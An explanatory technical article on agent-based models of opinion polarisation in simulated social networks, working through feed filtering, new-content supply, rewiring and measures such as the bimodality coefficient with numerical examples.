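# How feed filtering and the supply of new content affect polarisation in simulated social networks

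## Background: simulated opinions, feeds and polarisation

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Researchers in the field, mainly from physics, sociology and computer science, often use agent-based models. In these computer simulations, an agent represents each person and follows a few fixed rules. The researcher runs the rules many thousands of times across a population of agents and looks at the resulting pattern of opinions. In some models, the agents are social media users who post, repost and receive content through a feed. The researcher can change how the feed works and see whether the users end up in agreement or in two opposed camps.

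Disagreement was surprisingly hard to produce in simulations. In the earliest models, from the 1950s and 1960s, people who interact always move closer together in opinion. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) explain in *Models of Social Influence* that everyone therefore ends up agreeing, unless the network consists of parts with no links between them. Real communities often do not reach such agreement, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", meaning a population with two separate peaks of opinion. Much of the later work is a search for such assumptions.

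An agent-based model can show that a set of rules is enough to produce such a pattern, but not that the same rules operate among real people. Flache and colleagues judged in 2017 that the literature could not yet reliably explain or predict opinion change in any concrete setting.

### Users, followers and posts

In the models discussed here, a user's opinion is a number from −1 to 1. The sign shows which side of an issue the user takes, the size shows how far they lean, and 0 is the moderate position. Surveys use similar scales. The European Social Survey, for instance, asks people to place themselves between 0 and 10 on questions such as whether European unification should go further.

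On platforms such as Twitter (now X), a user can follow an account that doesn't follow them back. Many models therefore represent users as a network with an arrow from each user to every account they follow, and posts travel in the opposite direction, from an account to its followers. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) simulates recommendation systems on a network of this kind. Its users can also drop one link and form another, which is known as rewiring. Rewiring allows opinions and the network to influence each other.

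Older models had no posts. When two people met, each learned the other's opinion directly. *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) gave each post its own opinion number, which may differ from its author's. A user at 0.9 can therefore publish a post at −0.8, as people do when they quote an opponent to attack them. The gap between the post's opinion and the author's affects whether the author publishes it, through a rule called the posting filter. The gap between the author's opinion and a follower's affects whether the feed delivers the post to that follower, through the receiving filter.

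### How a post changes an opinion

The simplest rule of influence is averaging. Each user's new opinion is a weighted mean of their own opinion and those of others, with weights that add up to 1. For example, if a user at −0.4 gives their own view a weight of 0.7 and that of a contact at 0.6 a weight of 0.3, their new opinion is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.1. If the contact updates at the same time and also gives their own view a weight of 0.7, they move to 0.3. The gap between the two shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, then to 0.16 after another round. They converge on 0.1, and larger connected groups converge in much the same way.

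Bounded confidence adds the rule that users ignore opinions too far from their own. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) presents a version in which two randomly chosen users meet at each step. If the gap between their opinions is below a threshold, both move towards each other by a fixed fraction of the gap. Otherwise neither moves, on the reasoning that people so far apart "do not even bother to discuss". With a threshold of 0.5 and a fraction of 0.3, users at 0.1 and 0.5 move to 0.22 and 0.38, while users at 0.1 and 0.7 stay where they are.

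This small change can split a population. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), studied a version in which all users update at once, each taking the plain average of all opinions within the threshold. They started 625 users at random positions on a scale from 0 to 1. Their thresholds need doubling for comparison with those on the scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as long. In single runs from the same starting positions, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 led to consensus.

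The two camps begin to form at the ends of the scale, where users have neighbours on one side only and averaging therefore pulls them inwards. Opinions cluster a little way in from each end, and these clusters draw in users from sparser areas within the threshold, including some from the middle. Eventually a gap wider than the threshold opens in the centre. In this model the gap never closes, because users on each side ignore those on the other.

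The threshold needed for agreement depends partly on what counts as agreement. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001), in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, found a single cluster for thresholds above 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and several clusters below that. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in their review *Opinion dynamics*, give 0.5 as the threshold above which consensus is complete. The two figures probably differ because Deffuant and colleagues, when counting peaks of opinion, left out the groups of a few per cent that remained near the ends of the scale.

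The camps can also be temporary. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 users with a threshold of 0.2 and 8 with a threshold of 0.4. Two large clusters formed at first, so a simulation stopped early would have shown a polarised population. But the 8 open-minded users kept interacting with both clusters, which slowly merged.

Averaging and bounded confidence are both limited because every new opinion lies between existing ones, so the range of opinions can shrink but never grow. For example, if all opinions start between −0.3 and 0.3, none can reach −0.9.

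Repulsion removes that limitation by letting a post push a user away, usually because it is far from the user's own opinion. Suppose users move 0.1 towards any post within 1.0 of their own opinion and 0.1 away from any post beyond that. A user at 0.4 who receives a post at −0.8 is 1.2 away from it, so they move to 0.5. A second post at −0.8 moves them to 0.6, and enough such posts will move them to the end of the scale. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a probability of repulsion that increases with the gap. The evidence that people react this way is mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe experiments that looked for repulsion and found no reliable effect, and a later one that found weak signs of it where strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

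In a simulation, the choice between attraction and repulsion partly determines how a personalised feed affects polarisation. If people tend to move towards what they read, a feed that hides opposing views removes the posts that would have drawn the two sides together, and polarisation should rise. If people tend to recoil from opposing posts, the same feed prevents that reaction, and polarisation should fall. The simulations in *Polarization on Social Media*, a study that combines a model with an online experiment, confirm that different assumptions about influence lead to competing predictions about personalised feeds.

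### Consensus, polarisation and echo chambers

Consensus means that all users hold the same or nearly the same opinion. That opinion can be extreme, so a population entirely at 0.9 is in consensus. Partial agreement is harder to rank. Starnini and colleagues compare a population with 85% at −1 and 15% at 1 to another with 80% at 0 and 10% at each end. The first has a larger majority, but opinions differ less in the second, so neither can be called closer to consensus without a further criterion.

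"Polarisation" has several meanings, but the most important for these simulations is bimodal polarisation, in which opinions form two separate peaks on opposite sides of the scale. In its most severe form, two equal groups sit at −1 and 1. Fragmentation is a division into several groups, as with the 38 surviving opinions in Hegselmann and Krause's run. Real populations are usually more complicated. Starnini and colleagues cite an analysis of European Social Survey data in which opinions on political topics often form five peaks, with one in the centre, one at each end and one between the centre and each end. A simulation that ends with everyone in one or two tight clusters oversimplifies such data, though it may still isolate a mechanism.

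All of these terms describe users' opinions, not who follows whom. An echo chamber is a polarised state in which users are also connected mostly to others who share their opinion. For example, suppose half of 1,000 users have an opinion of −0.8 and half have an opinion of 0.8, and each follows ten accounts chosen at random. The population is clearly split, but there are no echo chambers, because the accounts a typical user follows have an average opinion of about 0, whichever camp the user belongs to. If every user keeps the same opinion but instead follows nine accounts from their own camp and one from the other, that average becomes 0.64 for users at 0.8 and −0.64 for users at −0.8, and there are two echo chambers.

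Researchers detect echo chambers, both in simulations and in real data, by comparing a user's opinion with the average opinion of the accounts around them. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that the distribution of opinions in their model can have two peaks without echo chambers. A network can also have tight communities without echo chambers, if opinions within each community vary as much as they do in the whole population.

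A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees caused by automated selection. The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term, which people often use interchangeably with "echo chamber". However, a person can be in a filter bubble without being in an echo chamber as defined here. This happens when someone follows accounts from both camps but their feed shows posts from only one.

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party and warmth towards one's own. Since the 1970s, surveys have measured it with "feeling thermometers", on which people rate parties and their supporters from 0 to 100. It differs from issue polarisation, which is the distance between people's opinions on issues. Two voters at −0.1 and 0.1 on taxation barely disagree about it but may still detest each other's parties. The users in the simulations of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues have a position on one issue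 and no feelings about groups, so the results directly concern only issue polarisation. This matters when comparing them with field experiments, some of which measure feelings towards the other party.

### Ranked feeds and limited attention

A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A ranked feed uses a program to choose and order posts, typically by predicting which ones the user will respond to. It may include posts from accounts the user does not follow. Posts near the top get more readers than posts far down, which may get almost none.

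Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that a ranking system gives to some content, relative to a chosen baseline. If 1,000 people would have seen a post in a chronological feed and 1,500 see it in the ranked one, the ranking has amplified it by 50%. If the baseline is instead an older ranking system that already favoured popular accounts, the new ranking might not have amplified the post at all.

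The simulated feeds are much cruder. In the baseline used by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the feed delivers every post to all of its author's friends, who read whatever arrives. Their receiving filter can only withhold posts from those friends. Some authors' posts therefore gain reach only relative to others that lose it, and no post goes directly to a stranger. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, by contrast, users receive posts from the recommendation system as well as from the accounts they follow.

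Ranking matters because nobody reads everything. Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012) modelled this limited attention in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, where a meme is any idea or piece of content that people copy from one another. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) summarises the model. Each user has a screen, where incoming memes appear, and a memory, which stores the memes they have posted. Both have limited room. A shorter time window reduces the available attention and increases competition between memes. In the simulation, a few memes spread very widely while most vanished, in line with data from Twitter, even though no meme was intrinsically better than any other. Limited attention and the structure of the network were enough to produce this difference.

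Gleeson, Ward and O'Sullivan (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, analysed a simplified model of how memes compete for space on users' screens. Each screen holds one meme, and every new post replaces the memes on the followers' screens, so one meme can gain a place only if another loses it. In certain limits, this competition holds the system at a tipping point where each posting of a meme leads, on average, to one further posting. As a result, most memes die out quickly by chance, while a few last for a very long time.

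The memes in that account carry no opinions. When memes do carry opinions, competition for space on the screen also determines which opinions people keep seeing. Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, combined the two lines of work by giving users in the earlier feed model a short memory list of received items, from which they can repost. Their model can be used to study when changing what the feed passes on, or how much new content enters, splits a simulated population in two.

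Oliveira and colleagues control the supply of new content with the innovation probability, µ, which is the chance that an active user offers a new item instead of one already in their memory list. The program draws each new item's opinion at random from the whole scale, so the opinion may be almost identical to one already in circulation, and "innovation" doesn't imply quality or originality. When µ = 1, every item offered is new, and when µ = 0, users can only pass around the items that were there at the start.

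It is hard to predict whether a larger supply of new content will increase or reduce polarisation. New items come from every part of the opinion scale, so they include moderate content that could draw two camps together as well as content from the opposite side that could drive them further apart.

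## One round of the model, step by step

In each round of Oliveira and colleagues' model, one user has a chance to post one item, which may change their followers' opinions and whom those followers follow. A round has five steps: activating, posting, receiving, realigning and rewiring. In the experiments with 1,000 users, a run lasts between 100,000 and a million rounds, so the average user gets between 100 and 1,000 chances to post.

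The worked example below follows one round. The author has an opinion of 0.6 and two followers, one at 0.4 and one at −0.5.

### Activating and posting

The program first picks a user at random, with the same chance for everyone. With probability µ, it draws a new item for that user, with an opinion θ anywhere from −1 to 1. Otherwise the user takes the item at the top of their memory list. The posting filter then gives the probability that the user posts the item. If they don't post it, the round ends and nobody's opinion changes.

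This probability depends on x, the gap between the item's opinion and the user's own. Under conflicting posting, it is

cos²(πx/2)

The angle is in radians, so π/2 is a right angle. The probability is 1 at a gap of 0, falls to 0 at a gap of 1, and rises back to 1 at a gap of 2.

Suppose the author at 0.6 draws a new item at 0.2. The gap is 0.4, so the author posts it with probability cos²(36°), or about 0.65. The probability is the same for an item at −1, which the author might post to attack it. But the author never posts an item at −0.4, where the gap is exactly 1. A user at 0, the middle of the scale, has no distant items to attack because no item is more than 1 away.

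Under aligned posting, the formula is the same up to a gap of 1, and the probability is 0 beyond that. The author still posts the item at 0.2 with a probability of 0.65, but never posts the one at −1. This cutoff makes extreme users post less often. Averaged over all possible new items, the chance that a user at 0 posts is one in two under either filter. For a user at 1, the chance is also one in two under conflicting posting, but one in four under aligned posting.

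The names of the two filters come from Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno's *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (2024). They intend conflicting posting to combine favouring information that confirms one's beliefs with reposting something with a critical note. Aligned posting represents users who want to look consistent to their followers. Their earlier model also had a uniform filter, under which users post everything they come across, and a mixed population in which each user permanently follows one of the three rules.

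### The memory list

The memory list holds up to α items. A newly received item goes to the top and the others move down one place. If the list was full, the bottom item drops out. When the user reposts the top item, that item moves to the bottom and the rest move up.

For example, suppose α = 3 and a user's list contains items at 0.3, −0.6 and 0.1, in that order. An item at 0.2 arrives, so the list becomes 0.2, 0.3, −0.6. If the user then reposts the item at 0.2, the list becomes 0.3, −0.6, 0.2. Users therefore favour recent items, but repost older ones if nothing new arrives.

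Items on the list must pass the posting filter. As the rules are written, an item moves to the bottom only when it is posted, so one that fails the filter stays at the top until a newer item arrives or the user tries again and it passes. Items enter the list whether the user agreed with them or was repelled by them, so under conflicting posting a user may post an item that repelled them.

*Dynamical opinion clusters exploration suite* (Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2025), which describes the software for these simulations, calls the list a proxy for the social media feed. Oliveira and colleagues set α to 1 in most of their experiments, so each user remembers only the last item they received. This is similar to the model of Gleeson and colleagues, in which each screen holds one meme.

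When µ = 1, the lists still fill up but nobody uses them, so the rules become those of the earlier model. The simulations still differ in that the earlier ones used mutual friendships, whereas the newer ones have followers who need not be followed back. This seems to affect polarisation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2024) found different levels of it from those in the earlier simulations and attributed this to the direction of the links.

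### Receiving

Once the author has posted the item, the program decides separately for each follower whether the feed delivers it. The probability depends on y, the gap between the author's opinion and the follower's, and on the recommendation control φ:

cos²(πy/2 + φ)

Changing φ slides the curve along the scale of opinion gaps. The table gives the delivery probability for several settings.

| Gap between author and follower | φ = 0 | φ = π/4 | φ = 3π/8 | φ = π/2 | φ = 3π/4 |
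|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |

With φ = 0, posts travel easily between users who agree and between users at opposite extremes, but not between users whose opinions are about 1 apart. With φ = π/2, the pattern reverses. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2024) interpret this second setting as a feed that skips posts between people who already agree and avoids fights between opposite extremes.

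In the example, the follower at 0.4 is 0.2 away from the author, and the follower at −0.5 is 1.1 away. With φ = 0, the feed delivers the post to the nearer follower with a probability of about 0.90 and to the farther one with a probability of about 0.02. With φ = π/2, the probabilities are about 0.10 and 0.98, so changing φ reverses which follower is likely to receive the post.

The first and last rows of the table are identical for every value of φ, so the filter can't favour pairs with identical opinions without equally favouring pairs at opposite extremes. The earlier model of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included an alternative without this constraint, cos²(πy/4 + φ), which changes half as fast. With φ = 0, its delivery probability falls steadily from 1 at a gap of 0 to 0 at a gap of 2, so it favours similar users, while with φ = π/2 it favours opposed ones.

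### Realigning

The opinion b of every follower who receives the item moves by a fixed step Δ, which is 0.1 in most of the experiments. It moves away from the item's opinion θ with probability d/2, where d = |θ − b| is the gap between the two opinions, and towards it otherwise. The author's opinion doesn't change.

The follower at 0.4 is 0.2 away from the item at 0.2. If they receive it, they have a 90% chance of moving towards it, to 0.3, and a 10% chance of moving away, to 0.5. The follower at −0.5 is 0.7 away, so they have a 65% chance of moving to −0.4 and a 35% chance of moving to −0.6.

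Users can react to an item however far it is from their own opinion, whereas in the bounded confidence models they stop reacting beyond a certain gap. A follower 1.8 away from an item, for example, has a one-in-ten chance of moving towards it. The size of the step doesn't depend on the gap, unlike in averaging models, where users move further in response to more distant opinions.

The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also keeps users' opinions between −1 and 1 and prevents overshooting. A user who moves towards an item less than Δ away stops at the item's opinion, so a user at 0.25 who moves towards the item at 0.2 ends up at 0.2.

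The published descriptions differ on what the follower moves towards or away from. *Modelling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the earlier paper, uses the author's opinion. The preprint, the 2024 algorithm and the paper by Oliveira and colleagues use the item. This matters in the example because the follower at 0.4 sits between the item at 0.2 and the author at 0.6. The calculations here use the item.

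### Rewiring

A follower who has just moved away from an item may also unfollow its author. Oliveira and colleagues describe the probability of this only in words, as proportional to the difference in opinion. The formula used here comes from the earlier model, and PyPI's *DOCES* page lists it as the simulation software's default. If the opinions of author and follower are y apart, the probability of unfollowing is 0 when y is at most 1, and cos²(πy/2) when y is larger. The probability is about 0.10 at a gap of 1.2, 0.5 at 1.5, and 1 at 2.

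The software measures the gap between follower and author after the follower has moved. A follower who recoils from 0.4 to 0.5 is then 0.1 from the author and stays. If the follower at −0.5 recoils to −0.6, the gap grows from 1.1 to 1.2, which raises the chance of unfollowing from about 2% to about 10%. A follower who moves towards the item never unfollows its author in that round, however much the two disagree.

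When a user unfollows someone, the program immediately replaces that account with one picked at random from the rest of the network. The new account's opinion may be just as far from the user's as the old one's was. Users in this model don't look for like-minded accounts, so any echo chambers must form because users unfollow selectively.

The feed also affects how often this happens, because users unfollow an author only in response to a post they receive. The follower at −0.5 has a 0.02 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.07% chance of receiving the item, recoiling and unfollowing the author when φ = 0. When φ = π/2, the chance is 0.98 × 0.35 × 0.10, or about 3.4%. Two users at opposite extremes never unfollow each other when φ = π/2, because the feed doesn't deliver either user's posts to the other.

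If nobody unfollows anyone during the round, the item may still spread further. A follower who received it now has it at the top of their memory list. Suppose the program picks one of these followers next, before anything else arrives, and gives them a chance to repost it. The follower who moved to 0.3 would repost it with a probability of about 0.98. The other follower would repost it with a probability of about 0.35 if they moved to −0.4, but only about 0.10 if they recoiled to −0.6. Each new user who posts the item adds one to the size of its cascade.

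### The average effect of an item

The random steps are easier to understand through their average. The following is a calculation from the published rules. A user at distance d from an item moves Δ towards it with probability 1 − d/2 and Δ away from it with probability d/2. The expected step towards the item is therefore

Δ(1 − d/2) − Δ(d/2) = Δ(1 − d)

Attraction is stronger than repulsion at distances below 1 and weaker at distances above 1, and the two cancel out at exactly 1. With Δ = 0.1, the follower at 0.4 moves an average of 0.08 towards the item if they receive it, and the follower at −0.5 moves an average of 0.03 towards it. A user 1.5 away from an item would move an average of 0.05 away from it. The formula needs small corrections for users less than Δ from the item, who stop when they reach it, and for users close to −1 or 1, who have no room to move outwards.

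Multiplying by the delivery probabilities gives the average effect of the post, including the times when it doesn't arrive. With φ = 0, the follower at 0.4 moves about 0.07 towards the item and the follower at −0.5 moves less than 0.001. With φ = π/2, they move about 0.008 and 0.03 respectively.

The formula also makes an item's effect depend on how extreme it is. No user is more than 1 away from an item at 0, so on average it draws users on both sides towards the centre. An item at 0.8 attracts users above −0.2 but repels those below, so extreme items can push the population apart.

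### Why a split requires an imbalance

The next calculation, also based on the published rules, shows that the attractions and repulsions balance exactly if items of all opinions reach users equally often.

For a user at 0.5, a quarter of the items are above them, at an average distance of 0.25, so the average step towards these items is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The other three quarters are below, at an average distance of 0.75, so the average step towards them is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Multiplying each average step by its share of the items gives 0.01875 in both directions, so the expected movement is zero.

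Upward and downward movements cancel on average for any opinion b more than one step from the ends of the scale. A share (1 − b)/2 of the items lies above the user, and the average step towards them is Δ(1 + b)/2. A share (1 + b)/2 lies below, with an average step of Δ(1 − b)/2. Multiplying the share by the average step gives Δ(1 − b²)/4 in both directions. Within one step of the ends, users can't make a full step outwards, so they drift slightly inwards.

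With zero drift, opinions still wander at random, because away from the ends each item is equally likely to move the user up or down. They should end up spread evenly across the scale. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found this uniform distribution in their simulations when users posted everything, the feed delivered everything and nobody could unfollow.

Repulsion alone is therefore not enough to split this population into two camps. Some items also have to arrive more often than others, and a filter can make that happen. Suppose the user at 0.5 stops receiving anything between −0.5 and 0.5. Items above 0.5 still attract them upwards, and items below −0.5 still repel them upwards, so they move up by an average of a little under 0.05 per item. A user at −0.5 with the same gap in their feed moves down by the same amount, so a feed without moderate items drives the two apart.

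Removing distant items has the opposite effect. If the user at 0.5 receives no items more than 1 away from them, they no longer see those between −1 and −0.5, which had been pushing them upwards. They now drift towards the centre by an average of about 0.008 per item.

A shortage of new content can create an imbalance even if every post reaches every follower. When µ is low, users keep passing around the same few items, which are unlikely to cover the scale evenly. In the extreme case of a single item at 0.8, users above −0.2 tend to gather around it, while users below −0.2 tend to move towards −1. New content matters in this model partly because it prevents a few items from having so much influence.

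### What the model leaves out

Delivery depends on the opinions of the author and the follower, not on the opinion in the item. Under conflicting posting, the author at 0.6 is as likely to post an item at −1 as one at 0.2. With φ = 0, the follower at 0.4 receives either item with a probability of 0.90. But the item at −1 is 1.4 away from the follower, who therefore has a 70% chance of recoiling from it. So a feed that connects like-minded users can still carry plenty of material they dislike. Real ranking systems can take a post's content into account, which this filter can't imitate.

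The feed also doesn't rank posts by predicted engagement. It has no record of what a follower has liked or reposted, and it passes or blocks each post without comparing it to others. Posts compete only through the memory list. Users read everything that arrives, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, suggesting that users could be allowed to discard posts and that the feed's rule could change over time.

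The model has no comments either. A user who posts an opposing item to attack it passes on only the item's number, so followers react as if the criticism weren't there. They also react the same way whether a trusted friend or a hated opponent posted the item. On a real platform, a mocking quotation of an extreme post probably affects readers differently from the post itself.

All users are equally likely to become active, whereas real platforms have some very active accounts and sudden bursts of posting. Oliveira and colleagues suggest adding both, because their model doesn't reproduce the largest cascades well. They also note that a round has no obvious equivalent in hours or days, so the simulations can't show how quickly a real population would polarise.

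Finally, a new item's opinion does not depend on its author's opinion. This makes sense if an item is a news story that the user happens to find, which is the kind of external information Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues describe, but less sense if users write the posts themselves. A population in which everyone is at −1 or 1 still encounters new moderate items as often as a population of moderates does. If real users write more extreme posts as they become more extreme, the model overstates how much moderate content a larger supply of new posts would bring.

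## How the simulations measure polarisation

A simulation of 1,000 users ends with 1,000 opinions. A histogram would show whether they form two peaks, but in one experiment Oliveira and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of settings, which is too many to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore reduce each final distribution to one or two numbers, which sometimes give a very different impression from the histogram.

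### The bimodality coefficient

Oliveira and colleagues treat a distribution of opinions as having two peaks when its bimodality coefficient (BC) is above 5/9. The formula is

BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

where n is the number of users, g is the skewness and k is the excess kurtosis. Skewness measures asymmetry and is 0 for a symmetric distribution. To find the kurtosis, divide each user's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power, and average over all users. Excess kurtosis is this average minus 3, which makes it 0 for a normal distribution.

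In a large population, the last term of the formula is almost exactly 3 (with 1,000 users, it is 3.009). This cancels the subtraction, leaving

BC = (g² + 1) / K

where K is the kurtosis before subtracting 3.

For symmetric distributions, BC is 1/K. A normal distribution has K = 3, so its BC is 1/3. If opinions are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average squared opinion is 1/3 and the average fourth power is 1/5, so K = (1/5)/(1/3)² = 9/5 and BC = 5/9. With two equal camps at −1 and 1, every user is one standard deviation from the mean, so K = 1 and BC = 1.

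The threshold is therefore the score expected for a uniform (completely flat) distribution, which is how *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) presents it. Oliveira and colleagues cite that paper but describe the threshold as an empirical result. Pfister and colleagues also warn that BC has no known probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test.

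Some opinion distributions with two peaks score below the BC threshold of 5/9. Suppose half the users have opinions normally distributed around 0.3 and half around −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The histogram dips in the middle to about two thirds of the height of the peaks, but BC is only 0.49. With the same standard deviation, the group means must be about 0.37 from zero for BC to pass the threshold.

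### Unequal camps

A more serious problem is that BC barely depends on the relative size of the camps. Suppose a share p of users hold one opinion and the remaining share q hold another. Then

g² = 1/(pq) − 4 and K = 1/(pq) − 3

so g² + 1 always equals K, and BC is always 1. With a 90 to 10 split, for example, pq is 0.09, g² is about 7.11 and K is about 8.11. The small camp makes the distribution very asymmetric, which raises the numerator, and puts a few users far from the mean, which raises the denominator by the same amount.

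K is always at least g² + 1, and equals it only if there are exactly two opinions. BC is therefore best understood as a measure of how close a population is to having just two opinions, whatever they are and however many users hold each.

The same happens when opinions vary within each camp. If the camps are centred on −0.7 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, BC is 0.93 for both an equal split and a 90 to 10 split. Even a 99 to 1 split scores 0.65, which is comfortably above the threshold, though most people would call it a consensus with a few dissenters. If the last dissenters join the majority, the score drops to 1/3.

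Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues noticed the same behaviour in their simulations. In one run, BC indicated one peak or two depending on how many users remained in a small group near 1. They say the score jumps suddenly because BC reflects the shape of the distribution but not the size of its peaks.

BC also doesn't depend on the camps' positions or the distance between them, because shifting or stretching a distribution changes neither its skewness nor its kurtosis. Two equal camps score 1 whether they are at 0.5 and 0.6 or at −1 and 1. BC is undefined if everyone has the same opinion, because the standard deviation is then zero.

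### Skewed distributions with one peak

Asymmetry can push BC over the threshold even when there is no second camp. Pfister and colleagues show this with invented sets of 100 values between 1 and 11, which can be converted to the opinion scale without changing BC. After conversion, one set has 41 users at 0.8, 21 at 0.6 and a thin tail down to −1. It has only one peak, but its BC is 0.73. A similar set with 30 users at 0.8 and a clear second peak of 17 users at −0.4 has a BC of only 0.67.

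A simulated population could easily look like the first set while it moves towards agreement near one end of the scale and some users lag behind. Pfister and colleagues recommend combining BC with the dip test, which checks how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. They advise looking at skewness and kurtosis separately and inspecting the histogram if the two results conflict.

### Balance

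Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that BC performed poorly when the peaks were unequal, so they added a second measure, called balance:

β = min(c₁, c₂) / max(c₁, c₂)

Here c₁ is the number of users with opinions below 0 and c₂ is the number above 0. Balance is 1 for two equal camps on opposite sides of 0 and 0.11 for a 90 to 10 split. It is 0 for camps at 0.5 and 0.6, because both are above 0.

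Balance is useful only alongside BC, because a population of moderates spread evenly around 0 also has a balance of 1. For Twitter users in the United States, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report a BC of 0.67 and a balance of 0.70 on gun control, and a BC of 0.60 and a balance of 0.91 on abortion. The smaller side therefore had about 41% of users on gun control and 48% on abortion.

Even together, BC and balance do not measure the distance between the camps. If half the users are at −0.01 and half at 0.01, both measures are 1, although every user is a moderate. Reporting the standard deviation as well would show the difference, since it is 0.01 for that population and 1 for camps at the ends of the scale.

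Oliveira and colleagues use BC without balance in their main results, so readers can't tell from a high score whether the camps are similar in size. This matters especially when φ is close to π/2, because in the earlier model balance tended to drop near that value under most posting rules.

### The neighbour map

BC and balance use only the users' opinions, so they can't detect echo chambers. To detect them, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues draw a map with one point per user. The horizontal position is the user's own opinion, and the vertical position is the average opinion of their neighbours in the network. In the later models, a user's neighbours are the accounts they follow.

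In the earlier example of two echo chambers, with camps at 0.8 and −0.8, the points lie at (0.8, 0.64) and (−0.8, −0.64), in the upper right and lower left of the map. If the same users follow ten accounts at random, the points gather around (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), so the population is polarised but not divided. If they follow nine opponents and one ally, the points move to (0.8, −0.64) and (−0.8, 0.64). Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call this pattern "conflict". Consensus appears as a single cluster, in which users and their neighbours hold about the same opinion.

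The map separates these cases well, but someone has to inspect it by eye. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not average maps over many runs, because averaging can blur different outcomes together.

### The homophilic coefficient

In their 2024 paper, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues summarise the map as a single number, the homophilic bimodality coefficient. They rotate the map by 45 degrees, keep only each point's position along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, and calculate BC for those positions. Because BC doesn't depend on scale, this gives the same result as adding each user's opinion to their neighbours' average opinion and calculating BC for the sums.

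In the echo chamber example above, the sums are 1.44 and −1.44, so the camps move further apart. In the conflict example, a user's opinion and their neighbours' average mostly cancel out, leaving sums of 0.16 and −0.16. The paper gives the following values for four example networks.

| Network | BC of opinions | Homophilic coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chambers | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Consensus | 0.237 | 0.226 |
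| Conflict | 0.961 | 0.415 |
| Polarised but not divided | 0.961 | 0.926 |

The coefficient works as intended in the first three cases but fails in the fourth, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues acknowledge. When the neighbours' averages are close to 0 for everyone, adding them to the original opinions changes little, so the sums keep the two peaks of those opinions. A network without echo chambers therefore scores much higher than one with them. A high value is evidence of echo chambers only if the neighbours' averages also form two peaks.

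The low score for conflict also depends on some irregularity in the network. If every user in the example follows exactly nine opponents, only two sums are possible, so the coefficient is 1. If each of the ten accounts instead has a 90% chance of being an opponent, the sums form a single peak at 0 and the coefficient falls to about 0.30.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared their coefficient with an existing measure based on how long it takes to travel through the network between users with opposite opinions. In generated networks with two communities of 500 users, the correlation between the measures was at least 0.97. But they calculated each correlation for a fixed density of links within and between the communities, varying only how far apart the opinions were. The test therefore shows that the measures respond similarly to more extreme opinions, but not that they respond similarly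 to how divided the network is. The new coefficient also has the practical advantage of working when rewiring has split the network into disconnected parts.

The ordinary correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of their neighbours would be a useful additional measure. In a polarised population, it is strongly positive when there are echo chambers, close to zero when the network is not divided, and negative when neighbours are in conflict.

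### L-moments

Oliveira and colleagues use L-moments to track how opinions change during a run. L-moments describe the shape of a distribution through the gaps between the opinions of a few randomly chosen users. The second L-moment, λ₂, is half the average gap between two users. The third, λ₃, uses three users ranked by opinion and is a third of the average value of the upper gap minus the lower gap. The fourth, λ₄, uses four ranked users and is a quarter of the average value of the distance between the highest and lowest opinions minus three times the middle gap.

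Dividing λ₃ and λ₄ by λ₂ gives two ratios that don't depend on scale. L-skewness, τ₃ = λ₃/λ₂, lies between −1 and 1, and L-kurtosis, τ₄ = λ₄/λ₂, lies between −1/4 and 1.

When opinions are uniformly distributed, the randomly chosen users are evenly spaced on average, so both ratios are 0. With two equal camps, τ₃ is 0 by symmetry and τ₄ has its lowest possible value, −1/4. For any population with only two opinions, τ₃ = 1 − 2p and τ₄ = 1 − 5p(1 − p), where p is the share of users holding the higher opinion. The table compares these ratios with the simpler measures.

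| Opinions | BC | Balance | τ₃ | τ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% at −1, 50% at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 90% at −1, 10% at 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
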